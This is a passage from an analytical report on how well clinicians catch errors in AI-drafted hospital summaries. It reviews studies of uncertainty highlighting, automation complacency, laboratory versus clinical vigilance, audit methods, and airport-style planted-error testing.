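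Participants trusted the accurate versions more than the altered ones. This difference was smaller among people who reported relying habitually on AI, and the bold type did not restore it. If clinicians are similar, those who use AI drafts every day may be the least sensitive to a faulty one, with or without highlights. However, the link with habitual reliance is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to rely on AI.

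Colors that indicate doubt can raise trust in a faulty answer. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's film roles next to a Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers had made about half of the answer wrong. Participants rated the AI system as more trustworthy when colors from red to green showed how well each phrase matched the source than when the same answer was in plain text. They also said the colors made the answer easier to check.

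Participants may reasonably have valued the system's openness about its mistakes. But they all saw the plain version first and then rated the same answer repeatedly, so familiarity may also have contributed to their ratings. The study did not test whether they could find the errors.

Do and colleagues also tried a version that colored only phrases with scores below a threshold. The choice matters for spillover because green marks a phrase as probably right, while readers must guess whether an uncolored phrase is right. If the software gives a wrong phrase a high score, green could make the error harder to catch than no color would. A reader study could test this by showing the invented cardiology appointment in green to some clinicians and without color to others.

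In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with different indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators had small effects on how participants first saw an answer, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Each indicator applied to a whole answer, like the traffic lights in the trial with physicians, so it could not cause spillover between passages.

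In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so they didn't need to. A clinician could likewise assume that an unflagged sentence had been verified and didn't need checking.

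### The evidence on spillover

The table compares the experiments that highlighted parts of a text. It includes the 18 people who used Mei and colleagues' tool to prepare long AI-written answers for a teammate.

| Study | Highlighted text | Way to check it | Separate result for unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker experiment | Suspected language errors | Reading the sentence | Yes, for five errors |
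| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Improbable or often-edited code | Running tests | For one omission only |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Low-confidence figures, in one version also high-confidence ones | Asking the tool again | No |
| *HoT* | Facts taken from the question | Rereading the question | No, one judgment per answer |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Improbable words | Links and web search | No, one judgment per answer |
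| *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* | Important passages | Original text alongside | No, trust only |
| Do and colleagues | Phrases or words, by match with the source | Source text alongside | No, ratings only |
| Mei and colleagues | Doubtful claims and relations | Five checks per answer | No |

Mei and colleagues limited users to five checks, much as clinicians have limited time. With their tool, users made an average of 0.1 checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.8 when they saw only a confidence label for each sentence. But each check used on a highlighted claim left one fewer for the rest of the text. The researchers did not count the errors that remained in the unmarked parts, so it is unknown whether the highlighting led users to miss more errors there.

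Only the spell-checker experiment measured spillover on several errors with a proper comparison, and it was clearly negative for the stronger students. The programmers' edits suggest that spillover was near zero, as do rough calculations for omissions in the clinician study by Bedi and colleagues, possibly because both groups had something besides the flags to direct their search. The programmers had tests, and the clinicians had instructions to look through the source for missing information. Clinicians who are only given a draft to sign would have neither tests nor such instructions.

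Negative spillover does not have to outweigh the benefit of flags. Suppose flags raise detection of flagged errors by 18 percentage points, as they raised the programmers' edits, and lower detection of unflagged errors by 20 points, as they would for a strong student who otherwise missed one error in five. With flag recall r, the net change in percentage points is

18r − 20(1 − r)

Overall detection would not change if the software caught about 53% of errors (r). Software that caught 88%, the share of hallucinated sentences that Bedi and colleagues' detector flagged, would raise overall detection by about 13 points. Software that caught 40% would lower it by about 5 points.

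These figures come from studies of computer code and a business letter, so they show the possible harm but don't predict what clinicians would do. The spell-checker result is also a reason to report spillover separately for clinicians who catch many errors without flags and for those who catch few. The best unaided readers have the most room to get worse at catching unflagged errors, and a hospital may rely on them to review its summaries.

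## Does the laboratory overstate vigilance?

Most people in the experiments so far knew that they were taking part in a study, worked for a few hours at most and had little else to attend to. These conditions may make readers more careful than they would be at work. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. Participants know that researchers are observing them, and they often guess that someone planted errors.
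2. Errors are more frequent in the study than in practice.
3. Sessions are short, so participants do not learn over months that the system is usually right.
4. Participants have no interruptions or competing work.
5. Each of these differences raises detection.

Therefore, clinicians detect a smaller share of errors in practice than in the study.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that nothing else about the laboratory lowers detection by as much as the four differences raise it. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of errors in a study and would catch only 40% without the four differences. If knowing their own patients then added 25 percentage points, they would catch 65% at work, even though all five premises are true.

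### Knowing that researchers are watching

Clinicians must consent to a reader study, so they usually know that someone will examine their work. Many will also work out what the researchers are counting. A clinician who finds a wrong apixaban dose in one summary and an invented appointment a few lines later may start looking for mistakes in every summary that follows.

The evidence that readers detect more errors when they know they are in a study is mostly indirect. The reading-speed experiment with medical students suggests that a reader's purpose matters, but it varied the students' instructions, not whether they were observed. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, searched more than 11,000 abstracts for research on how a study's setting affects people who interpret medical images, and found nothing that measured the effect of knowing one is in a study.

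Only one of the 12 included studies used readers who did not know they were in a study. In it, 129 people at a medical conference diagnosed five gastroscopy cases, two of which were identical except for misleading background information. Only 23% gave those two cases the same diagnosis. It is unclear whether this apparently poor vigilance would have improved if the readers had known about the study, because no informed group saw the same cases.

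The best objection is that participants know that no patient depends on them. Evans and colleagues also raised this about their laboratory readings, and Boone and colleagues suggest it as one reason radiologists might do worse in a laboratory. The physicians in the messaging study still missed most of the faulty drafts, so being observed does not guarantee vigilance.

Researchers can ask clinicians afterwards whether they suspected planted errors, but the answers are hard to interpret. Clinicians who catch more errors have more reason to become suspicious, so a link between suspicion and detection would not show that suspicion came first. A more informative test is to tell a randomly chosen half of the clinicians that the drafts may contain planted errors, then compare how many errors each half catches.

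### A higher error rate

Premise 2 is true of nearly every seeded-error study, and the prevalence effect is a good reason to think that this raises detection. Boone and colleagues cite two results from medical imaging that seem to disagree. Egglin and Feinstein had six readers look for blood clots on lung angiograms. The readers found 60% of the clots when 20% of the cases had one, and 75% when 60% of the cases had one. Gur's group had 14 readers examine chest X-rays and found no significant change in accuracy when the share of cases with a given abnormality rose from 2% to 28%.

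The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Gur's group measured accuracy as the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold for reporting an abnormality, so a shift in response bias alone can make readers miss more abnormalities without changing the area. The group also tested a narrow range of prevalence. Half of the studies that Boone and colleagues reviewed used sets in which 50% to 100% of cases were abnormal, as do many seeded-error studies.

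### Learning to rely on the system

The evidence for premise 3 comes mainly from aviation and process control, where people have supervised reliable machines for decades. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Participants monitored less well when the system was more reliable, when they had more experience with it and when monitoring was more demanding. The researchers also tested whether participants could catch a single failure over three sessions, a situation similar to that of a clinician who sees one bad draft after many good ones.

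Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same experiments. It adds that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were worse at monitoring. AHRQ applies this research to medicine and warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if AI rarely makes errors.

Three sessions are far less than months of work, however, and reliance can develop within one. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task for just over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a software aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of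 the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The researchers had told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So they stopped checking without months of experience with the aid or an exaggerated idea of its accuracy.

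This weakens premise 3, because a study lasting an afternoon can include a good deal of learned reliance, but it does not show how much more would develop over a year. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) propose that each time an aid is right, its user trusts it slightly more and checks it slightly less. If nothing goes wrong, the user has no reason to stop cutting back on checks. Failures have the opposite effect, and in their experiments with engineering students, failures affected users more strongly than successes did.

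On this account, how often the clinician *notices* a failure may matter most. Suppose one draft in 20 contains a serious error. A clinician who catches half of these errors is reminded that the software can fail once every 40 drafts on average. If the clinician starts checking less and catches only a fifth, the reminders come every 100 drafts, and the software appears to have improved even though only the checking has changed. In many studies every draft contains an error, so a clinician who catches half gets a reminder every second draft. This is a strong reason to expect more reliance in practice than in these studies, although nobody seems to have tested it with clinical summaries.

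#### Experience can also help

Experience can teach people which checks matter. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students supervised a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed its faults. Over time, they checked fewer of the readings that were useful but not needed to confirm a diagnosis. They kept checking nearly all the needed ones for all but the most complex faults. Clinicians who use AI drafts every day might learn that the drafts get follow-up plans wrong more often than ages, and spend more of their time checking the plans. Study participants who have never seen the software haven't had the chance to learn this.

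But students who checked thoroughly could still miss a wrong diagnosis. Up to half of those with the software followed its diagnosis the first time it was wrong. Of those 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. The students who caught it spent much longer on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking without seeing. A clinician could likewise open the medication list, glance at "apixaban 5 mg" and still sign a summary that says 2.5 mg. A study that measured vigilance only by how often clinicians opened the record would count this clinician as vigilant.

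A laboratory session can also last much longer than the few minutes a clinician takes to sign a draft at work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of reader studies in which performance declined most during a session when radiologists read 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each. Performance did not decline in sets of 27 to 50 mammograms, and in sets of 27, the radiologists found a larger share of cancers as the session went on. So a study with many summaries may understate vigilance because participants tire, whereas a study with a moderate number may overstate it because participants have time to warm up.

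### Interruptions and competing work

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments in this field, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. The students in Skitka's experiment had to keep the joystick moving throughout. A clinician who sits in a quiet room with one summary on the screen has no competing task, while a clinician on a ward may be answering calls about other patients. If the review is right, a quiet reader study leaves out one of the main causes of complacency.

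Commentators on medical AI make the same point about time. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to cursory approval. This is plausible, but they do not measure how many errors hurried clinicians miss.

A result from everyday radiology complicates premise 4. Boone and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Burnside and colleagues at a breast screening practice that began reading its mammograms in batches. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, and the cancer detection rate did not change significantly. The researchers attributed the improvement to fewer disruptions, so interruptions may have caused false alarms but not missed cancers. But few women in a screening program have cancer, so the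 study could have missed a sizable change in detection even with 9,522 examinations.

A seeded-error study could test the premise directly by giving some clinicians six minutes per summary and others twelve, or by interrupting half of the reviews with a phone call about another patient. Each condition would need summaries with and without flags to show whether time pressure or interruptions change the flags' effect.

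### What participants lack

Clinicians at work often know the patient. The doctor who treated the woman with pneumonia may remember that nobody arranged a cardiology appointment. A study participant would have to search the whole record to find that out. Prior knowledge probably helps less with the apixaban dose, because she was already taking the drug at home and the hospital doctor may have had no reason to think about the dose. A doctor who took over the ward that morning may know neither fact.

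Some evidence from imaging suggests that such knowledge matters. In an experiment by Meining and colleagues, which Boone and colleagues include in their review, two specialists reinterpreted 100 ultrasound examinations for cancers of the esophagus and pancreas. They did worse than they had in the clinic, but improved significantly when they had the patients' clinical information. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found clinical information has only a small effect on diagnostic accuracy. The effect could be larger for summaries, because the reader's whole task is to compare the summary with the facts of the case.

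AHRQ points out a possible limit to this advantage. People remember information better when they produce it themselves, so clinicians who use AI scribes may recall less about their patients than clinicians who write their own notes. As a hospital hands more of its writing to AI, its clinicians might gradually lose some of the knowledge that helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

Clinicians at work also bear responsibility for what they sign, which ought to make them more careful. The best available test of this is Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, in which airline pilots used to computerized cockpits flew simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. In a later analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord did perform better. But the researchers had not randomly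 assigned that feeling, and these pilots may simply have been more careful people.

Responsibility can also push clinicians toward accepting the software's judgment. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) gives the example of a thyroid nodule that looks benign to a specialist but that an AI tool marks as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool is right.

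Flags in a summary could create the same problem. A clinician may worry that signing a flagged potassium result would mean ignoring a warning, and so delete the result even though it is correct. Study participants risk nothing by dismissing a flag, so they may raise fewer false alarms than clinicians would at work.

Finally, clinicians at work can ask colleagues, while study participants usually work alone. A pharmacist could settle the apixaban dose in a minute. Asking helps clinicians who already doubt a sentence, but it cannot help them notice an error that looks normal to them. Access to colleagues is therefore more likely to increase the share of noticed errors that clinicians correct than the share of errors they notice.

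### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

The most direct test of the conclusion is to compare the same people in both settings. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, did this with nine experienced radiologists. In the laboratory, each radiologist read a set of mammograms that included some they had read in the clinic and others that none of the nine had read. About a quarter showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The researchers compared their laboratory decisions with the original clinical decisions on the same images.

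On average, performance was significantly better in the clinic (P = .035). Boone and colleagues add that the radiologists found a larger share of the cancers there and raised fewer false alarms. This is the opposite of what the argument implies, and it happened even though cancer was much more common in the laboratory. The radiologists also differed from one another more in the laboratory, so a reader study may exaggerate how much clinicians vary.

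Rutter and Taplin found a difference in the same direction in a study of 27 radiologists. Boone and colleagues note in their review that the available evidence suggests performance is worse in the laboratory than in daily work, although people expect it to be better away from the pressures of the job.

A better result in the clinic does not necessarily mean greater vigilance, however, because the radiologists had more help there, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*. In Gur and colleagues' study, radiologists could use computer-aided detection only in the clinic. In Rutter and Taplin's study, only the clinical readings included extra ultrasound and magnified images.

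Soh and colleagues tried to give readers the same information in the test as in the clinic. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms they had reported on in the previous five years. The share of cancers found and the share of healthy women cleared did not differ significantly between the test and the clinic. Scores on a combined measure of accuracy tended to be higher in the test, and the difference was statistically significant for three readers.

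The selection of cases may explain some of that increase. Each set was supposed to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although some sets had fewer missed cancers. In a complete set, the clinical detection rate was therefore about 50% by design. If a reader has a 70% chance of catching each of these cancers on any given day, the reader would catch about 70% of them on a second reading, an apparent improvement of 20 percentage points with no change in vigilance. The opposite bias arises if a set contains mainly cancers that the reader caught the first time.

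The mammography study by Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same chosen cases in both settings. Radiologists missed more of the cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, which supports the original argument. Together, these studies do not establish that the laboratory generally raises or lowers detection. The result seems to depend on what information readers have in each setting and how the researchers chose the cases.

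Studies of AI summaries still seem more likely than not to overstate detection, mainly because clinicians at work would notice so few errors that their reliance could keep growing. The main exception may be invented events in summaries checked by clinicians who know the patient well. A study that uses unfamiliar records could easily underestimate how many of those errors the treating doctor would catch.

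### Vigilance as a safeguard

In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable protection against AI errors and that hospitals should not depend on it in any case. They propose design strategies to make vigilance more effective.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues criticize the policy of having clinicians review and approve AI output, which the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend. They argue that the policy relies on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the mistakes of complex software. They also argue that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

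Neither position requires that laboratory studies overstate vigilance. If physicians miss two thirds of faulty drafts in a study, their review is a weak safeguard even if they perform the same at work. Radiologists did better in the clinic, but that does not show they did well enough. A review that catches one error in three still prevents some harm, so the criticism is strongest where a hospital treats the clinician's signature as its only protection.

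Duke Health's *Comment*, a summary of a commentary in npj Digital Medicine, lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A reader study normally supplies the last three by giving participants a time slot, an editable draft and instructions to correct it. A study can therefore show what clinicians achieve with all three, but a hospital has to provide them before it can expect similar results.

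### Detection and the benefit of flags

A study may estimate the benefit of flags correctly even if clinicians catch fewer errors in practice than in the study. If being observed raises detection by 20 percentage points both with and without flags, the difference in detection between the two conditions stays the same.

In this invented example, the software flags half of the errors. Clinicians in the study catch 50% of errors without flags, and in practice they catch only 30%. The overall rate with flags is the average of the rates for flagged and unflagged errors:

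| | Without flags | Flagged errors | Unflagged errors | Overall with flags | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 10 |
| Practice, larger benefit | 30% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 20 |
| Practice, same benefit | 30% | 55% | 25% | 40% | 10 |
| Practice, smaller benefit | 30% | 45% | 25% | 35% | 5 |

The study overestimates detection in all three versions of practice, with and without flags. But it underestimates the benefit of flags in one version, estimates it correctly in another and overestimates it in the third.

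Highlighting could help more in practice than in the laboratory, because hurried clinicians miss many errors that a flag would make obvious, and careful participants would have caught some of those errors anyway. Hurried clinicians also have less vigilance to lose, because they catch fewer unflagged errors to begin with.

The benefit could be smaller if clinicians learn to dismiss flags after months of false ones. Flags could even do harm if clinicians also stop reading most of the unflagged text. If half the errors were flagged, and clinicians caught 45% of those but only 10% of the rest, they would catch 27.5% overall, slightly less than without flags.

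Whether highlighting has the same benefit in the study and in practice depends on how researchers express that benefit. A 10-point gain in detection reduces missed errors by a fifth in the study, from 50% to 40%, but by only a seventh in practice, from 70% to 60%. Researchers should report detection rates both with and without highlighting, so that a hospital with a different starting rate can see the baseline for the gain.

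Time pressure, learned reliance and not being told to search for errors all give clinicians reasons to skip unflagged sentences. A study without these conditions will therefore probably underestimate the harm from spillover, unless clinicians at work would catch so few unflagged errors even without highlighting that it could hardly reduce the number. The effect on flagged errors is harder to predict, because time pressure may lead clinicians to concentrate on the flags, while experience with false flags may lead them to ignore flags.

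Skitka's experiment shows that people can become much less vigilant and still benefit from an aid. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Based on the average scores, students with the aid got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. That threshold is only rough, because students who saw the aid fail that often might have gone back to watching the gauges.

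## What happens in practice and how to test it there

To calculate a detection rate in practice, a hospital has to know how many errors its AI drafts contained and how many of those errors clinicians corrected before signing. Three studies tested AI drafts in conditions close to everyday use, but none counted both, and none showed clinicians uncertainty flags.

### NYU Langone, Stanford and a survey in Romania

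Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, used 100 past admissions to simulate the use of a drafting tool that NYU Langone Health in New York was preparing to pilot. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve a hospital course without knowing whether the AI or the patient's own doctors had written it. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

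Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing who had written them. They judged the doctors' version freer of false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, usually only slightly, and the AI version freer of them in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. They also rated the AI versions as more complete.

Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors, but nobody counted the errors before or after the editing. If a resident corrects two of four errors in an AI draft and misses the only error in a doctor's text, the AI version still ends up with more errors, even though the resident caught a larger share of its errors. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) add that the residents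 may have missed subtle errors because they had little time and did not know the patients.

The ten-week Stanford pilot took place in live care. Physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%) and gave feedback on 100 drafts, including 12 they had not used. They reported omissions in 25 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They also rated the harm that each draft could have caused if nobody had edited it. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract named after the tool, gives the full breakdown:

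| Possible harm from the unedited draft | Drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild, but unlikely | 9 |
| Mild, and likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate, and likely | 1 |

In the last case, the draft mentioned a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had finished the treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), independent reviewers decided that this draft posed no risk.

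These ratings come from the same physicians who reviewed the drafts for use. If a physician overlooked a wrong dose, the error is missing from the feedback and may still be in the signed summary. The pilot therefore shows which errors physicians noticed, but not what share of all errors they caught.

The survey's 70% verification rate is a less direct measure of error detection. In the survey, 56 regular users of generative AI at a Romanian hospital estimated what share of AI outputs they checked line by line. Most of them used ChatGPT, often for discharge summaries and referral letters. Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures how many documents they checked, not how well they checked them. If every document is equally likely to contain errors, clinicians who check 70% of documents and catch half of the errors in those, but none in the others, catch 35% overall. If they catch 90% of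 the errors in the documents they check, the overall rate is 63%.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* also found that users who had come across a clinically relevant error checked more outputs (74.1%) than those who had not (63.5%). The experience may have made them more careful, but people who check more outputs also have more chances to find an error.

### Comparing drafts with signed notes

Hospitals can often recover both the AI draft and the version the clinician signed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the two versions of 200 visit notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine's medical center. They sorted the changes into 713 units of one or more sentences. Of these, 27.3% involved medication and 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded, for example from "due to" to "likely due to".

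These edits cannot provide a detection rate because Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. In one note, the clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. The AI may have made a mistake, or the clinician may have reconsidered the diagnosis when the result arrived. The sample also left out every draft that clinicians signed unchanged.

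To get a detection rate from such a comparison, a hospital would need an independent review. The hospital would save each draft with the record as it stood at the time. Two reviewers who had not seen the signed version would compare the draft with the record and list the errors. Another person would then check which errors remained in the signed summary and whether the clinician had added new ones.

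Saving the record matters because the facts can change after the AI writes its draft. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the omissions at Stanford were events that happened after the overnight draft. A physician who adds such an event is updating the summary, not correcting an AI error. Rejected drafts also need a separate count, because if physicians tend to reject the worst drafts, a review of only the drafts they used will miss part of the benefit of their judgment.

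The reviewers will overlook some errors, and these will often be the ones that clinicians overlook too. Suppose a set of drafts contains 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones. Clinicians correct 60% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, so the true detection rate is 40%. If the reviewers find 90% of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones, whether or not clinicians corrected them, their list has 65 errors, of which clinicians corrected 31, giving an estimated rate of 48%. Adding errors that only came to light through the clinicians' edits would raise the estimate further, because clinicians caught all of those.

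An audit of signed notes does not expose patients to new errors, but a reviewer who finds a dangerous mistake in a signed summary has to tell the patient's doctors promptly. The review should therefore take place within days of discharge.

### Logging whether clinicians open the source

After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital with such links could log each click. In the invented summary, the log would show whether the doctor opened the source for the apixaban dose before signing, and how long the source stayed on screen.

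Logs cover every draft and do not depend on clinicians' memory or self-assessment. At Stanford, physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but time logs showed a saving of at most three minutes. Logs could reveal a similar gap between the share of documents clinicians say they check and the share they actually check.

A click is still weak evidence that a clinician caught an error. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students often opened the reading that contradicted the software but followed the software anyway. A doctor may also know the dose without clicking because they looked at the medication list an hour earlier. Click logs are more useful for comparing conditions. For example, they could show whether doctors open the source for unflagged drug doses less often when flags appear elsewhere. An audit of the same summaries would then show whether more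 errors got through.

### Switching flags on by ward or week

A hospital that introduces flags everywhere at once can only compare results before and after. The Stanford pilot had this weakness. Its comparison period ran from April to July and the pilot from August to October, so anything else that changed in August could have affected the results.

A better design randomizes which wards see flags, or in which weeks each ward sees them. The software should score every draft, including those shown without flags. Researchers then know which errors in those drafts would have been flagged, so they can measure both the benefit of flags and spillover. Unlike in a laboratory study, the errors differ between the two conditions, so the comparison needs enough errors for differences in difficulty to average out.

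Switching whole wards avoids some of the mixing that would occur if doctors who share patients had different displays. Switching by week keeps the same doctors in both conditions but risks carry-over, which longer periods reduce. NYU Langone has planned a randomized trial that gives only some clinicians the drafting tool, to measure note quality and charting time. A similar design could test flags.

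The main obstacle to testing in practice is the small number of serious errors. Stanford's unit used 219 AI drafts in ten weeks. At one serious error per 20 summaries, those drafts would contain about 11. Collecting 200 would take about 18 such units over the same period.

If each unit stays in one condition throughout, errors from the same unit also provide less information than independent ones. Researchers have to multiply the sample by about

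1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of errors per unit and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same unit. With m = 11 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.5, so the study needs about 27 units. Ruling out a five-point loss on unflagged errors would take more than 3,000 errors, or nearly 290 such units even before this correction. Only a large hospital group or a vendor with many customers could run that trial quickly.

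### Fake weapons in real baggage scans

Airports faced a similar shortage, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. They addressed it with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts images of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported its introduction in the United States, where the aviation regulator hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

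Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe two versions of threat image projection. For cabin baggage, the system projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto a passenger's bag at a random position. For checked baggage, it can show the X-ray of an entire fictional bag. Fictional bags do not work at the checkpoint, because screeners there can see the passengers and their luggage. But some fictional bags can be harmless, so the system can also measure false alarms.

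Screeners know that TIP monitors them, but not which images are fake. When they suspect a weapon, they press a button and immediately learn whether the system put it there. If it did, they have to inspect the bag again without the fake weapon. Otherwise, the bag goes for a further search. A message also appears when a screener misses a fake weapon.

The largest of these studies covers four years at one European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million fake images shown to 728 screeners, on 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more fake images also did better in the covert tests, with roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their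 score on the fake images. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than their detection rate for fake images, so the fake-image results overstated how well they would find a real weapon.

One reason may be that some fake images are easy to recognize. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. About a third looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag.

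TIP can also show how vigilance changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for research on airport security, describes a study in which the detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real weapons. Detection of fake images rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but perhaps only because the screeners had become familiar with the images.

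### Moving the method to patient records

In a hospital version, the software could draft a summary with the correct apixaban dose, 5 mg, and change it to 2.5 mg before the doctor opens the draft. The doctor would review the draft as usual and press "sign". The software would then restore the correct dose, show the doctor whether they caught the error, and prompt a second look before filing the summary.

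Planting a false sentence in a real draft is riskier than showing a screener a fake gun that exists only on the screen, because the false information can spread before anyone signs the draft. The doctor may read "2.5 mg" and prescribe that dose, or repeat it to the patient's family doctor on the phone. Colleagues may also read the draft. At NYU Langone, doctors keep a running summary of the admission that feeds into the discharge summary, so an error planted in the running summary could mislead the doctor on the night shift.

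Automatically removing a planted error can also leave false information in the document. If the doctor has added "reduced dose because of kidney function" to make sense of the error, restoring 5 mg leaves that false explanation in place. If the doctor has rewritten the sentence or copied it into a letter, the software may not find the error. It would be safer to discard the edited draft and have the doctor start again from a clean one, but this would add time to every test.

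#### Consent and ethics review

Clinicians could consent much as screeners accept monitoring. The hospital would tell them that some drafts contain planted errors, without saying which, and would explain who can see the results. The notice would probably make them more vigilant for a while, so researchers would need to wait before measuring or accept an estimate that is somewhat too high.

Patients present a harder problem, because they bear the risk. A hospital could ask each patient for permission to put a temporary false statement in their draft summary, but many would refuse, and some are too ill to decide. US federal research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent only if several conditions are met, including that the study poses no more than minimal risk. A board might accept that a planted error about an old, healed fracture meets that condition, but it would have much more difficulty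 accepting this for an error about a blood thinner. Yet limiting the study to harmless errors would reveal little about how clinicians handle dangerous ones.

A hospital might try to avoid ethics review by calling the program quality improvement. The NYU study was exempt on that basis, under the hospital's own certification procedure. That is defensible for a simulation with past admissions. Planting errors in current records exposes patients to a new risk, so an independent board should review it whatever the hospital calls it.

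#### Effects on trust

Knowing about planted errors could make clinicians trust AI drafts less, which would be useful if they now trust them too much. It could also make them stop using a helpful tool or start treating real errors as tests. A doctor who notices an invented appointment might assume the software will remove it and sign the draft without correcting it. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake weapon.

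Attaching consequences to individual physicians' scores would add to the distrust. In the European Union, screeners who detect too few fake images have to retrain, and some airports reward or penalize them for their scores. Hospitals could not do this fairly because each physician would see too few planted errors. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 fake images per screener for even a rough ranking. The 11 physicians at Stanford handled about 35 discharges each in ten weeks. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, each would see about one planted error in that time and would need almost 20 years to reach 100.

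Patients might also lose trust in the rest of their record if they learn that the hospital deliberately put a false statement in their draft, even if the software removed the statement in time.

#### Weighing the case

The argument for planting errors in live work is that it measures detection under real time pressure, with real patients and after months of experience with the software. It could also counteract the prevalence effect by making serious errors less rare. Patients are already exposed to AI errors that clinicians miss, so a program that made clinicians even slightly more vigilant could prevent more harm than it caused.

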